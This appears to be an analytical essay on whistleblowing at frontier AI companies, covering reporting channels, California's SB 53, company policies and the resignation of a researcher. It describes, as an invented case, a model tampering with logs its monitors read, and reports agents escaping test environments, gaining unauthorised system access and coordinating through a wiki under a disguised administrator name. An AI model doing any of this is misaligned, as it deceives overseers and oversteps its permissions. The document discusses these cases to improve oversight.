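
A company that doesn't want readers to mistake a paper for its official position can require a disclaimer. After a researcher leaves, the company's prepublication review should cover only confidential information from her old job, since the company has no good reason to inspect her new work.

### An unreported incident

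In an invented case, a model in ordinary internal use at a large frontier developer in California alters the logs that its human monitors read. The company discovers this on 1 September. An engineer on the monitoring team believes the alteration materially increases the risk of the model escaping control, which would make it a critical safety incident. If she is right, the company had until 16 September to report it. She finds no sign that it did, and plans to leave the company on 30 September.

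She should start with her manager, because the company may have filed a confidential report without telling her team. She can show him the altered logs and ask for the filing date. If he says the company decided that the deception didn't materially increase the risk, she should ask for its reasons in writing. Even if the company turns out to be right, the law protects her question as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that it had broken the rule.

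If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can write to the board. Her memo should give the dates, explain what the model did and state which decision she disputes. She should name only the colleagues the directors would need to interview. The directors can then compare her account with the company's assessment.

She can also go to the Attorney General at any time, without waiting for the board. It would be wise to do so before 30 September, because SB 53 protects a covered "employee" and doesn't mention former ones, whereas the federal bill expressly includes them. The company can't lawfully use an exit agreement to stop her from making this report while she works there. Because she suspects a violation of law, the federal trade secrets exception should cover any technical information she gives in confidence to report it. It would be safer for her to describe the relevant logs and say where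 the company keeps them, since taking copies home could start a separate dispute.

After the researcher leaves, she can report critical safety incidents through the form that the Office of Emergency Services must provide for the public. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so she should include enough detail for an official to check. If she had worked in New York, section 740 would also have protected her after she left.

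An outside evaluator might be able to tell her whether the model's behaviour was as serious as she thinks. Unless the company has authorised the conversation, she should ask about the general problem and leave out the company, the model and the logs.

Going to the press is the departing researcher's riskiest choice. She could publicly argue that every developer should have to disclose when its models tamper with monitoring, because that is an opinion about policy. But if she adds that her former employer hid such an incident, she reveals a confidential fact, and California law gives her no specific protection for telling the public, even if the claim is true.

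## Hearing disagreement before anyone leaves

The experiments on group decisions suggest that a dissenter is most useful while she can still take part in the decision. Often she needs no special procedure, as when OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a meeting is a poor place to object to a decision made by the person running it, so a company also needs a formal channel that bypasses him. If staff don't trust that channel, some will go outside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) identified sixteen cases in the year or so to February 2026 in which insiders anonymously took AI safety concerns to journalists.

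### One report, from start to finish

In an invented case, a researcher believes that her company tested an older, weaker version of a new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. The company plans to release the new version in ten days.

She should be able to report this in writing, by phone or in person. On the intake form, the company should ask what she saw herself, what she heard from others, which decision she disputes and how soon harm could follow. It shouldn't ask for proof, because she may not have permission to collect it. Within two working days, someone should acknowledge the report and tell her when she will next hear from the company.

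If a researcher wants to stay anonymous, the reporting system must still let the company ask her questions. Nobody can investigate a complaint that a test used "the wrong version" without knowing which test she means. Software alone can't keep her anonymous, because if only six people saw the test plan, describing it shows that she is probably one of them. The person handling the report should therefore agree with her on which details to pass on.

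The handler then decides how urgent the report is and who should look into it. The handler's pay and promotion shouldn't depend on anyone responsible for the release. With ten days left, the handler also needs same-day access to someone who can delay the release.

An investigator from another team, who knows enough to read the logs, should first establish as a matter of fact which version the testers used. Whether the difference matters is a judgment, so the investigator should get the researcher's and the testers' reasons in writing.

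The company's answer should state what the investigator found, what the company will do and why it rejected any part of her concern. Suppose the testers did use the older version, but later ran a shorter check on the new one and found no increase in ability. Once she knows this, she may drop her objection, or point out that the shorter check left out the hardest questions. She can't do either if the company tells her only that it takes all concerns seriously and has closed the case.

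If a researcher still disagrees after the company answers her report, she should be able to send both the report and the answer to a board committee without asking a manager. A hard technical dispute may then need a panel. The company should keep the report, the evidence, the answer and the names of the people who decided. A later investigator can then see, for example, that a complaint is the third about the same test. If the researcher resigns and says that nobody answered her, the board can check whether that is true.

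### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to do part of this. They must give covered employees (broadly, safety staff) a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the statute, according to the whistleblower section reproduced by FindLaw. Every month, the developer must tell the employee who made the report the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

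The monthly updates effectively require a channel that lets the company reply to anonymous reporters. LawAI values the quarterly reports as a check on the channel itself. But the statute sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, doesn't specify who should conduct it, and gives the reporter no right to appeal. A company could arguably comply by writing every month that it is still investigating and has taken no action. A quarterly report could also reach the directors long after the company had released the model.

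If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person. The wording doesn't forbid sharing it, however, so a company should ban this in its own policy.

A researcher needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The difference matters most for second-hand reports. Suppose she hears at lunch that a model copied itself to an outside server. She sincerely believes it, but she has seen no logs, and the colleague who told her heard it from someone else. She may report it, but if her employer identifies and dismisses her, a court may decide that what she heard did not give her reasonable cause.

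This gap matters because an internal channel is most useful for early hunches that someone else can easily check. People already tend to keep hunches to themselves. In a survey published by DEWR, Australia's employment department, 88% of respondents were willing to report corruption if they had direct access to the details. Only 45% would report it if they had a suspicion but no details, and 34% if they had only hearsay.

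A company can close the gap by promising not to punish any sincere report, however weak its basis. It should put the promise in employment contracts, because a policy alone may not be enforceable in court.

### What five companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) contains two procedures. Under one, OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or deliberate breaches of AI safety policy. It aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days, normally provides an update within 30 days, and may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases.

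The Compliance team and subject experts review AI safety concerns, though OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and they can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has a reasonable case for limiting the review in this way. A compliance officer shouldn't overrule scientists on a technical judgment, and making sure decision-makers have all the facts would fix the main failure in the hidden-profile experiments. But a researcher who disagrees with the decision itself may learn only that the right people made it. The policy doesn't set a deadline for these reviews or promise the researcher an explanation.

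The classification therefore matters, and it isn't always obvious. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its published plan for managing severe risks, as a safety concern. If the failure was deliberate, it could also count as misconduct and be investigated.

OpenAI also promises to protect reports made in "good faith", but it defines good faith as having a reasonable belief. It describes knowingly false reports as bad faith. The researcher who sincerely repeated lunchtime gossip may fit neither description, so the policy leaves her about as uncertain as SB 53 does.

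AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI made about the previous version. AIWI found no commitment in the policy to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports, and no way to appeal. OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report can't tell that from the policy.

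Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025 and has since revised it. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risk, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern him. An expert recipient will understand a technical report quickly, but an independent recipient would be better, because a report that the company broke its scaling policy may implicitly criticize the officer even if it doesn't mention him.

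Google's public Code of Conduct covers employees and contractors and forbids retaliation. In its November 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. Yet the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. Outsiders can't resolve the contradiction because Google's detailed policy is not public.

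xAI had the least to show. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), its stated reason for keeping its policy private was that it applied only to xAI employees. That doesn't explain much, since the public has an interest in whether those employees can report a danger.

| Company | Who may use the channel | Who receives reports | What it promises | What is unpublished |
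|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, contractors and other service providers; more groups where EU law requires | Compliance, managers, HR, Legal and others | Deadlines for misconduct cases; notice when a safety review ends | How many reports it gets and what happens to them |
| Anthropic | Staff, directors and apparently research partners | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Anonymity; no retaliation; monitoring of whether the company follows the policy | Policies on other misconduct; results of the monitoring |
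| Google DeepMind | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Board, an ethics officer, Compliance, Legal, HR or an outside party | Deadlines of 7, 30 and 90 days, by its 2025 answers | The detailed policy |
| Meta | A broad group, by the institute's 2026 rating | Several channels, including one run by an outside provider | No retaliation; regular training | A full whistleblowing policy; any deadlines |
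| xAI | Employees | Legal, HR or a manager, by its 2025 answers | Anonymity, without stated technical safeguards; no deadlines | The whole policy |

The institute rated the policies on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much, because some of the scores are doubtful. For instance, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it.

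The institute also gives 0 where it has no information, so a company can raise its score just by answering questions. Meta scored 0 for its AI-specific protections in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), before it took part in the survey, and 8 in July 2026, after it did. Some of that rise may come from better disclosure rather than a better policy.

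### The campaign to publish

In July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, AIWI began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. By the end of 2025 Anthropic had published its partial policy, but Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. One company, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

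Publishing a whistleblowing policy poses little risk to trade secrets when the policy explains whom to email and how long an answer takes. AI companies have argued that laws protecting whistleblowers could expose trade secrets, which is a serious objection to some disclosures. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives publishing the policy online as an example of a healthy risk culture. METR (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter.

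The campaign also wants companies to publish results, such as how many reports they received and how many complaints of retaliation. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics about whistleblowing cases. None of the major AI companies did. A developer with a small safety team has some reason for caution, because an entry such as "one report about biological testing, upheld" could identify the person who made the report. Publishing only annual totals for the whole company would avoid most of that risk.

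AIWI's interviews with current and former staff suggest that many don't know about their company's channel or don't understand it. One person expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage people from even finding out how to report.

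Survey evidence is more limited. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer doubted that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They give no sample size, so the result could rest on only a few people. It also concerns government rather than the companies' own channels, though it suggests that those channels matter more, since staff see little point in going to the government.

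AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers how companies evaluate concerns and what stops people from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the organisers include trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. These questions may keep out impostors, but people with a grievance will probably still be more likely to take part.

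### Evidence from other industries

In the largest study of internal reporting, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports had fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts.

The number of reports depends on how willing staff are to make them as well as on how many problems there are, so a company with more reports can have fewer unresolved problems. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious problems a year, and managers fix every problem that staff report. If staff report 16 at the first company and four at the second, the first has four problems left that could end in court and the second has 16.

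The correlation doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Good managers may both earn their staff's trust and obey the law, in which case a badly run company could install the same hotline and gain little. A better test would introduce a new channel to offices at different times, in random order, and compare the results. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety. A company can take a serious risk of catastrophe for years without anyone suing, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

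Other evidence is more mixed. EQS, which sells reporting systems, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct had uncovered over 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. The consultancy EY surveyed 5,464 people, from ordinary staff to board members, in 53 countries and territories between October 2023 and January 2024, and 54% of those who had used a whistleblowing channel had felt pressure not to (Insurance Journal, 2024). The surveys suggest that channels can find problems even where many people discourage their use.

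Internal reporting can also be riskier for the employee than going to a regulator. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally. According to AIWI, so had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the rest. The true ratio could be quite different, but it is plausible that internal reporters face more retaliation, because an employer can't punish someone it hasn't identified.

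The law can add to this risk. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the SEC. AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern internally. Companies could make that advice less necessary by paying for the lawyer.

### Exit interviews

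Even a good channel will miss some disagreements. An exit interview gives the company another chance to hear them, and the researcher may speak more freely because she no longer needs a promotion. She may still need a reference or permission to sell shares, so the interviewer should have no say in either. The company should also keep the interview separate from any discussion of her exit agreement.

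Useful questions include:

- Which safety decision did you disagree with most, and what did you see yourself?
- Whom did you tell, and what answer did you get?
- Did you decide not to report anything, and if so, why?
- What evidence would change your mind?
- Does anything need attention before the next release?
- Who else knows about this, including anyone who disagrees with you?

The company should interview everyone who leaves, because those who seem content may have been keeping quiet. It should also put the same questions to some employees who stay, since leavers alone are a skewed sample. A second interview six months later may bring out things a leaver was too angry or cautious to mention at first.

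The interviewer should come from outside the departing researcher's management line and know enough to follow a technical answer. A generalist from an outside firm could write down "concerns about evaluations" and miss that the testers used the wrong model, though an outside firm may seem more neutral. The institution could pair an outside interviewer with a researcher from another team, if the departing researcher agrees.

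Before starting, the interviewer should explain who will see the answers and what can't stay confidential, such as an immediate danger to life. The person who runs the reporting channel should see the full notes, and the board's safety committee should see every safety concern, with the researcher's name removed if she prefers. Her former manager should see only themes drawn from several interviews. She should get a copy of the notes to correct. The company should promise not to use the notes to discipline her or prepare a public attack on her. Otherwise, people who leave later will learn to hide their real reasons and say, for example, that they are leaving for their families.

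### Measuring the channel

Directors need some way to tell whether the channel works, but every obvious number has more than one explanation.

| Measure | Encouraging result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | A rise, because more people trust the channel | The company may have become more dangerous, or one dispute may have produced ten reports |
| Days to a reasoned answer | A fall, because reports get prompt attention | Investigators can save time by rejecting reports without looking into them |
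| Share of reports upheld | A moderate share, because investigators sometimes side with the reporter | A high share may mean that people report only when certain; a low one may reflect biased investigators or many early hunches |
| Reporters' jobs and pay a year later | No worse than those of similar colleagues | Unhappy people often leave anyway, and the figures omit anonymous reporters |
| Staff who feel safe raising concerns | At least 70%, the Future of Life Institute's benchmark | Frightened people may not answer honestly, and the survey misses those who have left |

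Averages can hide the most important case. If a company answers nine reports in five days each and the tenth in 200 days, the median is five days and the mean is 24.5. The tenth may be the only one that accused a senior executive. Directors should therefore see the slowest cases individually, along with any case that a manager asked to close.

The outcome a year later is the hardest figure for a company to improve by changing its paperwork, and the most likely to reveal quiet retaliation, such as a small bonus or a transfer to a dull project. OpenAI's check after 30 to 45 days would probably miss these if the next pay review came later. In the July 2026 index, no company got any credit for monitoring retaliation for 12 months or for regularly measuring how well its system works.

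Even this measure is unreliable when few people report. Suppose eight researchers use the channel in a year and three have left a year later, when 15% of similar colleagues normally leave. That 38% rate looks terrible, but chance alone would produce three or more departures about one time in ten. Eight people are too few for any statistical test to settle whether reporters are more likely to leave, so a director can learn more by reading the eight files and calling the three who left.

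## Judging the criticism apart from the critic's motives

Somebody has to work out which parts of a complaint are true, whether it arrives through an internal channel or in a newspaper. Public arguments about departing researchers often skip this and go straight to who funds them, who their friends are and what they hope to gain. Those questions can be relevant, but they are a poor place to start because almost any fact about a critic can look suspicious. If a researcher leaves with valuable shares, people say she objected only after getting rich, and if she leaves with none, they say she had nothing to lose.

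### Sorting the claims

A reviewer can deal with a public criticism in five steps:

1. Split the statement into claims that could be true or false separately.
2. Label each one as an observed fact, a report of what other people believe, a forecast or a value judgement.
3. Write down what would confirm or refute it.
4. Look for that evidence, and for corroboration from people who aren't repeating the critic.
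5. If a claim still rests on the critic's word, ask whether she had a reason to make it even if it was false.

Suppose a researcher writes that her company recklessly skipped a biological weapons test because managers cared more about the launch date, and that someone will use the model to make a pathogen within a year. Her claim that the company skipped the test is one of observed fact, and the company's records should settle it. Her claim about the managers' priorities is a report of other people's beliefs, so the reviewer needs to know what the managers said and to whom. Her claim about the pathogen is a forecast that nobody can confirm today, but testers can find out whether the model gives useful help with making one. "Recklessly" is a value judgement, which depends on the facts and on how much risk a company may take.

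Sorting the claims keeps evidence for one from being mistaken for evidence for another. Even if ten colleagues confirm that the managers were in a hurry, the company may still have run the test. Sorting also keeps a company from rebutting only the forecast, usually the easiest claim to dispute, and leaving the missing test unexplained. Writing down in advance what evidence each claim requires makes it harder for either side to change the standard after seeing the result.

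### When motive matters

A critic's motive affects how much others should trust her unsupported claims, but not what an authentic document shows, the result of a repeatable test or whether an argument is valid.

Suppose a board again starts with a 20% estimate that the company broke a safety commitment. A former researcher accuses the company of breaking it, but she is so angry about her dismissal that there was a 90% chance she would say so whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 90, or 1, so the estimate stays at 20%. Her anger makes her accusation worthless as evidence without making the company any more likely to be innocent.

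She then produces a test log, which the board's engineers confirm is authentic. They judge that such a log would exist in 80% of cases where a company had broken the commitment and 4% of cases where it hadn't. The log is therefore 20 times as likely to exist if the company broke the commitment, which raises the odds that it did from 1:4 to 20:4, a probability of 83%. The log would be just as informative if it came from a colleague who wasn't angry.

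A critic's motive can still matter when the evidence is a document. A hostile critic is more likely to forge one, which is why the engineers checked, and may also select a genuine one unfairly. If each of 1,000 harmless emails has a 0.5% chance of looking damning out of context, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. A critic who has searched them all can therefore find an email that looks damning about almost any company. The remedy is to read the rest of the correspondence, which the company usually has.

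Giving something up to speak is evidence that a critic is sincere, but not that she is right, since people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Her word is good evidence only if she is sincere and was also in a position to know.

The ad hominem fallacy is attacking a person instead of what she said, as when someone dismisses a flaw in a safety test because the person who found it wants to sell a book. The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he had thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream wasn't evidence for or against the structure, which chemists tested in other ways.

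It can be reasonable to consider the source of a criticism. Courts let lawyers question a witness about bias because the jury often has only the witness's word. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that some personal attacks are reasonable for similar reasons. It is also fair to ask about a critic's interests when she wants people to defer to her expertise, or when a company is deciding whether to appoint her to a panel. But it is a fallacy to treat those interests as refuting a claim that people can check without relying on her.

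### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, when it was already the 9th in Europe. He had spent about three years in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He announced his departure in seven posts on X, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish translation, and gave several interviews that week. His main claims sort as follows:

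| Claim | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities are growing and the growth isn't slowing | Observed fact | Scores on fixed tests over time |
| Models often recognise that someone is testing them | Observed fact | Records of their reasoning during tests |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and executives admit more fear in private than in public | Report of others' beliefs | An anonymous staff survey; statements by named executives |
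| Many at OpenAI haven't absorbed the stakes; people at Anthropic have, but think they must get there first | Report of others' beliefs | The same survey, comparing the two companies |
| AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and gain real power | Forecast | Dated predictions about specific abilities |
| Recent incidents have made it more feasible for US companies to agree on a slower pace | Forecast | Whether they sign and keep such an agreement |
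| Neither company is acting responsibly | Value judgement | Agreement on a standard, then a check of the company's conduct |
| A private company shouldn't start the final stage of the race | Value judgement | Argument about who may impose such a risk |

Few of these are accusations that a regulator could investigate. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz making the same objection. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company. Coxon seems to agree. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what researchers already discuss privately.

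The lack of documents makes the thread much less useful to an investigator, but it doesn't make the claims false. Without documents, several of the claims rest partly on Coxon's word, so his motives matter more than they would if he had published a test log.

### Checking the claims

The claim that executives and researchers fear extinction is the best corroborated. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years, while Coxon was writing about the end of the decade, roughly four years away. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger therefore confirmed that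 people at Anthropic hold this belief, but not that they share Coxon's timetable.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, went further on some points. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which closely matches Coxon's account of how people at Anthropic think.

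Joe Benton also backed Coxon's account, but he is a weaker witness than he first appeared. Lichtenberg counted him among Anthropic's safety researchers, but Hindustan Times reports that he had left in late August for the evaluator METR. He and Coxon had also been on the same British mathematical olympiad team. Benton knew Anthropic well and may be entirely right, but a board should treat him as a former employee who left recently and has an old connection to Coxon. That leaves Hubinger and Marks as the current employees who backed Coxon by name.

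Some evidence predates the thread, so it can't have come from Coxon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*. His warning supports the claim that senior people are afraid, but it slightly weakens the claims that they hide their fear and that OpenAI's staff haven't absorbed the stakes, at least in his case. The July letter on pacing shows that worry about speed was widespread, but people can want a slower pace without expecting extinction.

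It is much less clear how many people at these companies share the belief. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both say that AI "could kill us all". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. The Next Web noted that many serious researchers give much lower figures, some close to zero. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. But the respondents weren't a sample of OpenAI or Anthropic staff, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. An anonymous survey of the two companies' staff, with a fixed date and a choice of percentages, would be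 far better evidence than more posts on X.

Even if everyone at both companies believed in the danger, that wouldn't show how large it is. Their opinion is some evidence, because they work with models that outsiders haven't seen. But such probabilities "are not measurements", as The Next Web put it, and nobody has a record of past extinctions to check them against.

Coxon's claim that neither company is acting responsibly sounds like an allegation of misconduct, but is a complaint that taking part in the race is irresponsible in itself. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race ends up cutting corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarised his interview with the Wall Street Journal,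 reported that he found Anthropic's safety work sincere but thought that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon's statement that he didn't see Anthropic cutting corners is credible, since an example would have helped his case. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic, because he worked there briefly and not on the safety team. If he had a 20% chance of noticing a serious compromise, his not having seen one has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which would lower a prior estimate of 20% that one occurred only to about 17%.

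"Racing" is easier to check, because companies have training schedules, budgets and published goals. Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model, on 28 August. That was about five weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly competing hard, but both had also paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions.

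The incidents of that summer give Coxon's forecasts some support. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that both companies' models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objected to describing such systems in human terms but listed three major containment failures. In one, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki to coordinate their work and edited it under a name that matched its administrator's except for one lookalike Cyrillic letter. These cases show that current systems can get past some barriers without anyone telling them to, but not that a system will soon be able to hack "anything", a word that leaves no way to tell when the forecast has failed. Coxon gave a date for a related warning when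 he told the Wall Street Journal that events could be out of control by the end of 2027, but he described this only as a possibility, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't happen.

The forecast about pacing was more accurate. Within a week, the heads of several rival developers had publicly backed a slower pace, but they hadn't signed an agreement, and the reaction to Coxon's thread may have been one reason they spoke.

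Finally, Coxon argued that the companies are taking a risk with everyone's life, which nobody should do without extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. Coxon concluded that the companies shouldn't go ahead, because they have no right to such confidence. An opponent could deny that the risk is large, or reply that if careful companies stop, careless ones will build the same systems a little later. The second reply is Anthropic's reason for existing, and whether it succeeds depends on what competitors would do, not on Coxon's finances.

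### Coxon's motives and circumstances

Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. This answers the suspicion that he was advertising how powerful its models are, and it is some evidence that he was sincere, though he didn't say how much the shares were worth. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, that he had no financial stake in Anthropic. Both are reasonable descriptions of someone who gives up shares he hasn't yet earned. Neither affects whether Hubinger holds the belief Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff.

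He still has shares in OpenAI, which could bias his comparison of the two companies. But if he wanted to protect their value, or stay on good terms with the company that controls when he can sell them, he would have been less critical of OpenAI. He wrote that its staff understood the stakes less well than Anthropic's did. He may also have a future interest in public concern about AI. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reported that he plans to write independent commentary or perhaps work for an auditing body, and demand for both rises when people are worried about AI. That is a reason to discount his more dramatic forecasts a little where they have no other support.

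How long Coxon worked at Anthropic affects how much he could have learned there, and accounts conflict. He told Axios that he had been there for four months. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) put it at less than two, and quoted the writer Jordan Schachtel, who cited a photograph he had traced to a conference on 8 July. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gave four months but also repeated a conflicting report that Coxon had joined in July.

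Four months is the best-supported figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic. He gave it on the record, his former employer could check it, and it fits his statement that he left two months short of the six he needed for his shares to vest. That would put his start in early May. A conference photograph is weak evidence of who employed him. A dated contract would settle the matter, but the exact length matters little, because even four months is a short time in which to judge a company of several thousand people. His statement that he spent three years "at both" companies is accurate as a total, though a reader could easily think he spent much longer at Anthropic than he did. He had been at OpenAI since 2023, so he was in a far better position to describe people's attitudes there.

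The publicity was more organised than it looked. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts with an interest in AI policy reposted it within 15 minutes, according to The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. As paddo pointed out, it is ordinary practice to give a newspaper an early interview on condition that it waits to publish. Someone who sincerely thinks the world is in danger would want a large audience, and so would a cynic, so the planning is weak evidence about Coxon's motives.

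Coxon's denials are a bigger problem for him. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on his "whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered, "Not at all." The publication Pirate Wires later reported that he had been working with a communications firm with clients in AI safety. It cited two people familiar with the arrangement and an email about booking an interview that same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to its questions.

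Coxon made a narrower denial to the Washington Post, saying he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before he posted it. Althouse (2026) noted in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* that this did not rule out help from individuals, or help afterwards. Coxon also acknowledged that a group chat of about ten people helped spread the post, and he told Hindustan Times that he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. His denial to the Post may well be true, since RedState dates the email to the day after the thread. His answer to Baier is hard to defend if the firm was already helping him when he gave it.

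If that answer was misleading, people should be less willing to rely on Coxon's word alone. This matters most for his claim that executives admit more fear in private than in public, because he gave no names and the conversations left no public record. Marks's statement about senior staff still supports part of that claim. The claims about progress in AI and about models recognising tests don't depend on Coxon's honesty.

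The most elaborate allegation concerns funding. Townhall reported that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who supports stricter AI rules and has invested in Anthropic. The Stanford Review described a coordinated effort by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. It traced donations, online forum accounts, marriages and former relationships among people who signed, organised or investigated warnings about AI.

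A scholarship from four years earlier is weak evidence that anyone directed what Coxon wrote in 2026. The theories about who benefits also conflict. Some of his critics see a campaign to hold back Anthropic's competitors through regulation, but his thread accused Anthropic itself and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be needed. Townhall granted that none of this necessarily disproved his claims. In November, Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called organisations tied to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex". People in the movement replied that it has no leader and that its members interpret its values differently.

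If Coxon, his supporters and the people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in share friends, funders and assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. But the investigation, by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, produced a 91-page report, and anyone who doubts it should look for errors in its account of what the agents did. Rejecting the report because of whom its authors used to date would be an example of the genetic fallacy, since their past relationships have no bearing on whether that account is accurate.

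Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, made a better argument in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt but argued that Coxon had it before he joined an AI company. If so, the fear can't have come from what he saw there, which makes it weaker evidence about what happens inside such companies. Coxon had in fact read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, while at school.

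Coxon's behaviour at OpenAI only partly fits this picture. A former colleague, Will DePue, described him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns, and a friend failed to talk him out of pretraining work because it might be dangerous. Coxon said he had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He apparently believed in the danger when he arrived and later changed his mind about whether anyone would deal with it in time. His resignation is therefore some evidence about whether the danger will be dealt with in time, but very little about whether it exists.

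### The company and the colleagues who agreed

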